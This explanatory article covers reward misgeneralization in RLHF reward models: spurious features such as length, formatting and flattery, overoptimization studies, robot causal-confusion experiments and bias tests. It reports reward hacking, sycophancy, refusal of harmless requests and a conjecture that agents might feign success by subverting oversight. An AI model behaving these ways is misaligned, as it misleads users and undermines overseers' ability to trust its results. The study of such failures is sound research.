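# Reward misgeneralization from spurious features, and information-bottleneck reward models as a remedy

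## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to misgeneralize?

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human judgments and then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The score is only an estimate of what people want. A reward model can learn to score a feature that happened to accompany the preferred answers in its training data, such as length, and the language model then learns to produce more of that feature. Researchers call the reward model's error *reward misgeneralization* and the language model's exploitation of it *reward hacking*. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed reducing the error in the reward model itself with an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much information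 the model can retain about each answer before scoring it.

People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, or to write down a rule for good answers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this the method's main attraction. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a program with a test suite, a developer can use a script to check the result instead of a learned score. Advice, summaries and most conversation have no answer key, and developers still use learned reward models for them in 2026. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), developers also use them to rerank candidate answers, filter data and evaluate other models automatically.

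### From example answers to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant, and the usual pipeline still has the same steps. In the first step, contractors wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to produce answers like these on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning*, and it produces the *SFT model*.

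Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine candidate answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into *preference pairs*, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a courteous apology with a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The first answer was presumably preferred because it is courteous, but it is also longer and contains a ready-made draft, and the label does not record which difference mattered. Labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73%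 of the time.

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with its last layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a number. To connect scores with labels, developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Zeng and colleagues derive this formula by modeling the annotator as a fallible judge who perceives each answer's true reward plus some random noise and picks the answer that seems better. The formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve.

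If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

Training minimises the average of the following loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the annotator preferred A, the loss on this pair is 0.31; if the annotator had preferred B, it would be 1.31. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore pushes the scores harder on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

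### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log p. The unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2 and the nat if it is natural, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 73% of the time has 0.84 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. The loss above is also measured in nats. A reward model that scores both answers equally gives each a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice, so its loss on every pair is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

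*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y | X) is what remains of it, on average, once X is known. Take pairs in which exactly one answer contains a bulleted list, and shuffle the order of the two answers. Beforehand, the annotator's choice between first and second is a fair coin, 1 bit. Now suppose the answer with the list won in 80% of the pairs. For someone who knows where the list is, the choice is an 80/20 coin with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The mutual information between list and label is the difference, 0.28 bits. It would be zero if lists won half the time and a full bit if they always won.

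A reward model that scored lists 1.39 points higher and ignored everything else would predict this 80%. Its average loss would be 0.72 bits instead of 1, and the saving of 0.28 bits equals the mutual information. The saving is the same whether annotators liked the lists themselves or liked careful writing by people who happened to use lists.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last step the language model under training, now called the *policy*, starts as the SFT model and writes answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. No human judges these answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is to maximise the average of

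r(answer) − λ · KL(policy ‖ SFT model).

The second term is the *KL penalty*. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. If the SFT model chose between two answers with equal probability and the policy now chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. At 99% it is 0.64. The penalty is λ times the divergence, and it is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

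### Misgeneralization and its neighbours

Casper and colleagues use the term reward misgeneralization for cases where a reward model learns from correctly labelled comparisons but is still a poor proxy for human judgment. They explain that many scoring rules fit the same comparisons, sometimes even with unlimited data. Training settles on one of these rules, which may base the score on some accidental property of the answers. For the letter to the professor, "prefer the courteous answer" and "prefer the answer that contains a draft" both reproduce the label, but the two rules can favor different answers on the next prompt.

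Miao and colleagues take the term from there but shift its meaning somewhat. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of their work, describes misgeneralization as *overfitting* to spurious features. Overfitting ordinarily results from limited samples, and more data reduces it. More data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity that Casper and colleagues have in mind, because the misleading feature still accompanies the good answers. A remedy for overfitting may therefore not resolve that ambiguity.

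Misgeneralization differs from choosing a bad reward, where the training target itself is wrong and even a reward model that learned it perfectly would train the policy toward the wrong behavior. Casper and colleagues count the attempt to represent a diverse society with a single reward function as an example of a badly chosen reward. In the studies they review, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers in 63 to 77% of cases. Standard training treats the disagreements as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. Faulty feedback can have a similar effect. In one experiment they describe, annotators watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object instead of reaching for it.

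*Goal misgeneralization*, by contrast, is a fault of the policy. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it as the competent pursuit of an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. They stress that it can occur even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a standard example, in which a game agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, collecting the coin correlated closely with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head there.

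These faults can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A second reward model sometimes helps. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the training reward model gave high scores to refusals of a harmless question about yogurt, while an independent reward model gave them low scores. The categories also overlap by definition, because a misgeneralized reward model gives the policy a badly specified reward no matter how careful the annotators were.

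Reward hacking, also called *overoptimization*, happens later, when the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while real quality stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define overoptimization more narrowly in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, requiring that a higher learned score accompany a strictly lower true reward. The broader definition, which includes cases where the true reward only plateaus, is more common.

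### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak guarantee

Researchers usually test a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs held out from training that it ranks as the annotators did. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only answers from the current policy, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other answers may poorly predict its accuracy on these.

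Training is meant to change the policy's answers, so the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike those it learned from. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a *distribution shift*. A reward model that cannot represent human judgment exactly learns the approximation that best fits the SFT model's answers, but a different approximation would be best for the new policy's answers. More pairs from the SFT model only help it learn the first approximation more precisely, so the error can persist even with unlimited data. The paper's correction retrains the reward model on the existing pairs, giving more weight to answers that the current policy would be likely to write.

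The policy also drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Zeng and colleagues show that, under the objective above, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the SFT model times e^(r/λ). *RewardBench 2* (2025), a study built around a benchmark for reward models, used λ = 0.05 in its main PPO runs. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by one point, which corresponds to a 73% preference in the Bradley–Terry formula. At λ = 0.05, that point multiplies the answer's odds against an equally good one by e^20, or about 485 million. Actual training stops far short of this ideal, and reward models differ in the scale of their scores, but the pressure is in the same direction.

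Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is trained on a reward model's score. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the *gold reward*. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score is the *proxy reward*. As the policy trained on the proxy, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Annotator mistakes cannot explain the fall, because the gold model labelled every pair by its own score.

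In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would, but did not raise the gold reward achieved at a given distance from the SFT model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

The distance the policy can usefully move depends only weakly on the amount of preference data. In the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore extend the useful distance by 2.3 nats. Ignoring constants, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by about 11%. The derivation treats the true reward of each answer as an independent draw, with no features shared between answers, so the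 returns to more data are slow even without spurious features.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and training results in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *RewardBench 2*, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, and their benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picks. But in PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and top scorers from a different model family than the policy often did not improve it. This contrast fits the account of drift, because picking from 16 samples keeps the answers close to what the language model already writes (at most 1.8 nats away by the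 formula that Gao and colleagues use). Poor results can also have causes other than reward hacking. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores.

Drift does not always spoil a reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge model's reward with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote during a training run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and it did not rise as the answers grew longer. That check needs an answer key, which the student's letter does not have. For reward models in general, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends judging the trained policy by independent tests and watching for answers whose unusually high scores have little other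 support.

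## Why does a reward model learn features that people do not care about?

A reward model's training loss depends only on how well its scores predict the annotators' choices. Any property of the answers that helps predict those choices lowers the loss, whether or not people care about it. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting patterns, confidence markers and template-like phrases among the properties that reward models learn as shortcuts.

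### Three kinds of spurious feature

A *spurious feature* is a property of an answer that affects the reward model's score but does not make the answer better. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) separate an answer's causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, from its spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the causal attributes, and that this would still hold if somebody repeated the data collection with other annotators or another source of answers. Correlations involving spurious attributes might change. They also assume that an answer has far more spurious attributes than causal ones, and that nobody has a full list of the spurious ones.

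Spurious features match the labels for different reasons, and the choice of remedy depends on the reason. A *label-unrelated feature* has no real relation to the labels, and a reward model learns it only by fitting chance patterns in the sample. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, exactly one answer contains a semicolon, and that answer happens to win 60 times. If the annotators did not care about semicolons, and semicolons do not go with better writing, the answer with the semicolon will win about half of the next 10,000 such pairs.

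A *label-correlated feature* predicts the labels because it occurs alongside real quality in the training data. In the late-assignment example, the courteous letter was also the longer one. If careful answers are usually longer, length will predict the annotators' choices in new data from the same source, even if no annotator thought about length.

An *annotator-driven feature* is one that influences annotators' preferences, although they would not endorse it on reflection. Flattery is the usual example. Someone who asks for comments on an essay may prefer an answer that praises it to one that identifies its weak argument. Flattery then causes the label, so a method that keeps the features that cause labels would keep flattery. Classifying it as spurious requires a judgment that the labels do not provide.

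The same property can fall into different categories in different datasets. For example, length is label-correlated when good answers need more words, but annotator-driven when tired annotators mistake a long answer for a careful one. The labels can look the same in both cases.

### Chance patterns and wrong labels

With few pairs, many irrelevant features look predictive. If a feature has no relation to the label, its wins in 100 pairs behave like heads in 100 coin tosses, and the chance of 60 or more is about 2.8%. Among 1,000 such features, all independent, about 28 would win at least 60 of their 100 pairs, and about 28 would lose at least 60. With 10,000 pairs per feature, only about 3 of the 1,000 would win less than 48.5% or more than 51.5% of their pairs.

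Wrong labels make the problem worse. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they erred independently around one common standard, each gave the wrong label about 16% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. The model often ranks mislabelled pairs against their labels, and training adjusts the model most on pairs ranked this way. Because the quality of the answers cannot explain a wrong label, the model can lower the loss on such a pair only by making all its predictions less confident or by scoring some other property that sets the pair apart.

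Random mistakes do less harm in a large sample. Suppose annotators choose the better answer in 90% of pairs, whatever else the answers contain. With unlimited data, a model that can measure quality perfectly learns to score the better answer ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, above the worse one, and gives other features no weight. Mistakes that lean in one direction do not average out, so if annotators tend to err towards the flattering answer, the model learns to reward flattery.

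### Features that are easier to compute than quality

A network has to know the subject and follow the argument to judge whether an answer is correct, but it can measure length very easily. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* (how well it predicts the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). The researchers varied the two independently and found that availability can outweigh predictivity, so a network relies on the easier feature more than its predictivity justifies. Their theory predicts this bias for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer but not for a linear one. The evidence on natural data comes from image classifiers, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in reward models.

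Availability also depends on the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes experiments in which a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. The networks learned one shortcut faster than the true label on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found similar shortcuts in learned rewards. They trained their networks directly on the true reward, so annotator mistakes cannot explain the result. In one task, an agent earns a reward of 1 for stepping onto a goal block. The network learned to output a reward of about 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which works because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers deleted the block from the image, the network still output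 a reward close to 1. In the video game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. In Breakout it depended on the ball, because the score display changes one step too late to be useful.

A wrong rule does not always do harm. With a second goal block on the grid, the learned reward gave quite different values from the true one, yet policies trained on either reward performed almost equally well. Michaud and colleagues add that this would change if the grid had an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn nothing.

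### An example with correctness and length

A reward model can favor a feature that is easy to compute over one that people care about, even without chance patterns in the data. Suppose each pair has a more correct answer and a longer answer, which may be the same one. Annotators choose the more correct answer in 90% of pairs, regardless of length. The longer answer is the more correct one in 80% of pairs. The network measures length exactly but identifies the more correct answer only 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of length and of the annotators' mistakes.

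Length matches the label if the longer answer is more correct and the annotator chose well, or if it is less correct and the annotator chose badly. The same reasoning applies to the network's reading:

length: 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 74%

reading: 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 66%

Length therefore predicts the label better and carries more information about it. The network can use both features, so their value depends on what happens when they point to different answers.

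| Length points to | Reading points to | Share of training pairs | Share once length and correctness are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| the more correct answer | the more correct answer | 56% | 35% |
| the more correct answer | the less correct answer | 24% | 15% |
| the less correct answer | the more correct answer | 14% | 35% |
| the less correct answer | the less correct answer | 6% | 15% |

Before taking the reading into account, the chance that the longer answer is the more correct one is 80%. If it is, a conflict arises only when the reading errs, which happens 30% of the time. If it is not, a conflict arises when the reading is right, which happens 70% of the time. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

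P(longer answer is more correct, given a conflict) = (0.8 · 0.3) / (0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

When one answer is longer and the other seems more correct, annotators choose the longer one about 61% of the time, after accounting for their mistakes. The ranking that matches the most labels therefore puts the longer answer first in every such conflict, and collecting more pairs from the same source does not change the proportions. In a Bradley–Terry model that adds up points for the two features, the best fit with unlimited data gives an answer 0.98 points for being longer and 0.55 for seeming more correct.

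Even if annotators always chose the more correct answer, length would match the label in 80% of pairs, and the model's reading of correctness would match it in 70%. When the two disagreed, length would still be right 63% of the time, so perfect labels would not help. A more accurate reading would, because above 80% accuracy it would be right in most disagreements.

Reinforcement learning then changes the proportions, because the reward model gives almost a point for length and the policy learns to lengthen weak answers as well as good ones. Suppose this continues until the longer answer is more correct only half the time, as in the last column of the table. When length and the reading conflict, length is then right in 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35), or 30%, of cases, and the reading is right in the other 70%. The reward model still matches 74% of the labels on held-out pairs from the original source.

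*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem mathematically for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs with a logistic loss like the one above, but without a separate reward model. The analysis covers policies in which a weighted sum of features determines the log-probability of an answer. According to a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a spurious feature gains weight in two ways. Preferred answers may contain more of it on average, so that it predicts the winner directly. Differences in the feature may also correlate with differences in real quality, which makes them partly predictive of the winner. Both effects come from the distribution of the pairs, so training on more pairs from the same distribution does not remove them.

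In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue more broadly that DPO and RLHF give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in training, even if no preference in the data is wrong. The example of correctness and length suggests a limit to this claim. If the network measured correctness perfectly, the best fit would give length no weight, however strongly the two correlated.

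The difficulty may matter more for capable agents. Thornley and colleagues consider *apparent success* as an example of a spurious feature. During training, the best way to appear successful is usually to behave well. An agent with more freedom may be able to appear successful by subverting oversight, and appearing successful would then no longer correlate with behaving well. This is a conjecture about future systems rather than an experimental finding.

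### Many reward functions fit the same comparisons

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define mathematically the problem that Casper and colleagues describe, that many scoring rules fit the same comparisons. They call a reward *partially identifiable* if several reward functions remain consistent with the data even in the limit of infinite data.

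Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate. A learner that sees f(R) might settle on any reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). Let g(R) be what the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if every such R′ also gives g(R′) = g(R).

Skalse and colleagues apply this to agents that move through a series of states while humans compare whole *trajectories*, or records of what an agent did. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and unlimited comparisons cover every trajectory the agent could follow, the comparisons determine almost everything about the reward. They can't determine the reward for steps the agent can never reach, or detect a change that shifts the total reward of all trajectories by the same constant. Human inconsistency helps because a judge who never errs reveals only which trajectory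 is better, not by how much. If a judge prefers the better trajectory 73% of the time, the gap is about 1 point.

As long as the environment stays the same, neither freedom affects which policy is best. But a new environment may allow steps that were impossible before, and the old comparisons don't constrain the reward for those steps. Skalse and colleagues note that if the agent can reach very different states, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to choose some rules over others that fit equally well.

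A language model can in principle write any text, but preference pairs cover only a tiny share of possible answers. Different rules can fit these pairs, and the reward model's tendency to favor easily computed features helps determine which rule it learns. That rule then scores the policy's answers even after they drift away from those in the pairs.

### Causal confusion in robot tasks

*Causal confusion* means that a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. Michaud and colleagues illustrate it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A learner may learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light did not cause the driver to brake. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion in reward learning *reward confusion*.

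Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of the problem in rewards learned from preferences. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. To obtain good and bad trajectories, they mixed random actions into an expert policy's actions. They then labelled pairs of trajectories using a known true reward. For each task, they trained a small reward network on 52,326 of these comparisons and trained a policy on the learned reward.

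| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the failure came from the reward rather than from the reinforcement learning.

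The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. States with high reward had slightly higher velocities in the training data, so the reward network had learned to give higher scores to higher velocities. When the researchers removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities, performance improved greatly.

This did not solve the feeding task, where the network misused a relevant input. In almost all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network could treat the signed distance between them as if it were the absolute distance. Moving the spoon past the mouth made the signed distance negative and raised the score, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

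On the scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger networks, only relevant inputs and perfect labels, but the policy still failed. Performance rose sharply once they added an input indicating whether a scratch had succeeded. They suspect the network had learned simple correlations between a few variables, because the true rule combines many variables that matter only in certain contexts. Their explanation agrees with the account of availability above.

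Tien and colleagues also added different kinds of noise, such as flipping 10% of the labels at random. Test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies became much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behavior than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. In another feeding experiment, the researchers hid the food from the reward model. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward also couldn't see the food, but it succeeded 99.0% of the time.

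These networks had only two hidden layers and took measurements of a robot's state as input, so the success rates do not apply to language models. The rates still show how wide the gap between held-out accuracy and training results can become.

### Which causes more data would cure

Training on more pairs from the same source removes chance patterns and the label-unrelated features learned from them. It also weakens the effect of random labelling mistakes. But the model still relies on label-correlated features wherever it cannot detect quality well enough, and it only learns the annotators' taste for flattery more precisely. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports robot experiments in which standard methods improved only marginally between 200 and 2,000 comparisons, and attributes this to the additional samples reinforcing the reliance on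 spurious features.

The number of pairs can also overstate how much behavior a dataset covers. The robot study used 52,326 pairs, which is exactly the number that 324 trajectories can form. If Tien and colleagues compared every trajectory with every other, the network learned from only 324 distinct trajectories.

More data can help a network assess quality if it lacked examples, but not if it lacked the necessary knowledge or evidence. For example, no number of labels would let the feeding robot's reward model detect the hidden food.

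Larger datasets can also narrow the range of rewards that fit the data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on identical preference data with identical settings, so any consistent difference between them came from the pretrained models. They then scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. This difference shrank with more data, and roughly 100,000 preference pairs seemed necessary to mitigate it. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, which may be why the influence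 of pretraining on their scores lasts so long.

Developers can reduce a reward model's reliance on a spurious feature by changing the mix of training pairs, not just by collecting more of the same kind. In the example of correctness and length, suppose that for every seven existing pairs, developers add one in which the shorter answer is more correct. The share of pairs in which the longer answer is more correct falls from 80% to 70%, and length then predicts correctness no better than the network's reading does. If they instead add six such pairs for every ten existing ones, the share falls to 50%, and the best-fitting model gives no points for length. To collect these pairs, developers must already suspect that length is a problem and be able to judge correctness without relying on it. The method does not work for flattery if the same annotators label the new pairs, because they would again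 choose the flattering answer.

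## Which irrelevant features do trained reward models score, and what happens when a policy is trained on them?

If the better answers in a dataset are usually longer, even a perfect judge of quality would give longer answers higher scores on average, so this correlation alone doesn't show that a reward model rewards length itself. To test whether a reward model rewards a feature itself, researchers compare answers that differ in that feature and in as little else as possible. They also need a standard for which answer should score higher, such as a known solution or a vote by human readers.

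### Length

Shen and colleagues (2023) and Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models often favor longer answers even when the extra words add nothing of substance, as cited in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). Singhal and colleagues also found that length correlated with the labels in preference datasets, so reward models could have learned the preference from that data.

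Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, because a correct solution stays correct at any length. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would rank the two correct versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

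All five models failed this test. The oldest, built from the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance on solutions of similar length, but it usually ranked the correct solution higher when it was the wordy one. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

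The same study shows that a raw correlation between length and score can be misleading. On the answers in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, yet Skywork-Llama-8B penalised length in the controlled test. The correlation was also weaker among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy has to choose between. With 64 answers to each of 512 everyday prompts, its absolute value averaged 0.10 across the five models.

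### Why some reward for length is legitimate

Extra words can add information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that reward rises with length when the added text is informative, and that reward levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a reward model without length correction. It concludes that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real informativeness and is irreducible.

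Even an example written to illustrate verbosity can fail to separate length from information. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare two answers about the benefits of exercise. The short one lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long one is clumsy but adds jogging and cycling as examples, a duration of 30 minutes a day, and the stress hormone cortisol. Someone planning to take up exercise could reasonably prefer the long answer, while someone who wanted a one-line summary would find the extra details irrelevant. Whether a detail counts as padding depends on the reader and the question, and a preference label doesn't include information about either.

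Fein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by allowing a reward model to take length into account, as long as wordiness alone does not make it rank a wrong answer above a right one. This standard works for math problems, but the letter to the professor has no wrong answer to compare with, and they acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

### Formatting, jargon and stock phrases

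Bharadwaj and colleagues used human votes as their standard instead. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, such as a numbered list, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, helps cancel side effects of the rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers compared these votes with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and of three commercial language models acting as judges.

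The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordy version in 60.1%. Most people also chose the lists, and the models went against the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. Judged by agreement with the majority, the preference for lists is hardly a bias, unless people would reject it on reflection. For jargon and vague answers, the models went against the majority in more than half of the pairs. With 100 pairs per feature, sampling error alone can shift these figures by up to about 10 percentage points.

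A slight imbalance in the training data may have been enough to cause the preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Across all five features in the study, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for humans.

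Stock phrases are easier to isolate, because a researcher can add one without changing the rest of the answer. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions with known solutions. They argue that a reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong one. All five reward models instead favored confident wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected all five.

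Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. The test did not control for answer quality, so part of the correlation may arise because some language models write better answers.

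### Agreement with the user

To test for *sycophancy*, or undue agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion, so errors it would have made anyway cannot explain a switch to another option. The table shows how often each reward model favored the suggested answer.

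| Reward model | User suggests the correct answer | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |

The ideal figures would be 100% and 0%. The DeBERTa model abandoned the correct answer about 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so much of its 63.3% may come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. AllenAI-Llama-8B's results fit deference better, since it almost always kept a correct answer that the user endorsed but sided with a wrong suggestion more than half the time. Agreement is also hard to classify as irrelevant, because users are often right. When the researchers tried to suppress it inside the reward models, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement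 with correct ones or causing other harm.

By contrast, reward models chose flattering answers over neutral ones about as often as people did, roughly half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared to classical techniques. The models' choices still differed from the human majority's on about 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two judges who each choose flattery half the time, independently of each other. The commercial language models chose flattery in about 75 to 85% of pairs.

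### Refusal of harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a harmless programming question that a safety-trained language model may refuse because of its wording. A reward model contributes to such refusals if it scores them above helpful answers, as in the earlier yogurt example.

*RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, contains a test for this error. It has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, where a helpful answer should score higher than a refusal, and 154 prompts that a model should refuse, where the refusal should score higher. The test needs both groups because a reward model that always favored helpful-looking answers would get a perfect score on the first, and one that always favored refusals would get a perfect score on the second. A finished assistant's refusals are weaker evidence about its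 reward model, because supervised fine-tuning can also teach refusal.

### How easily small changes flip a choice

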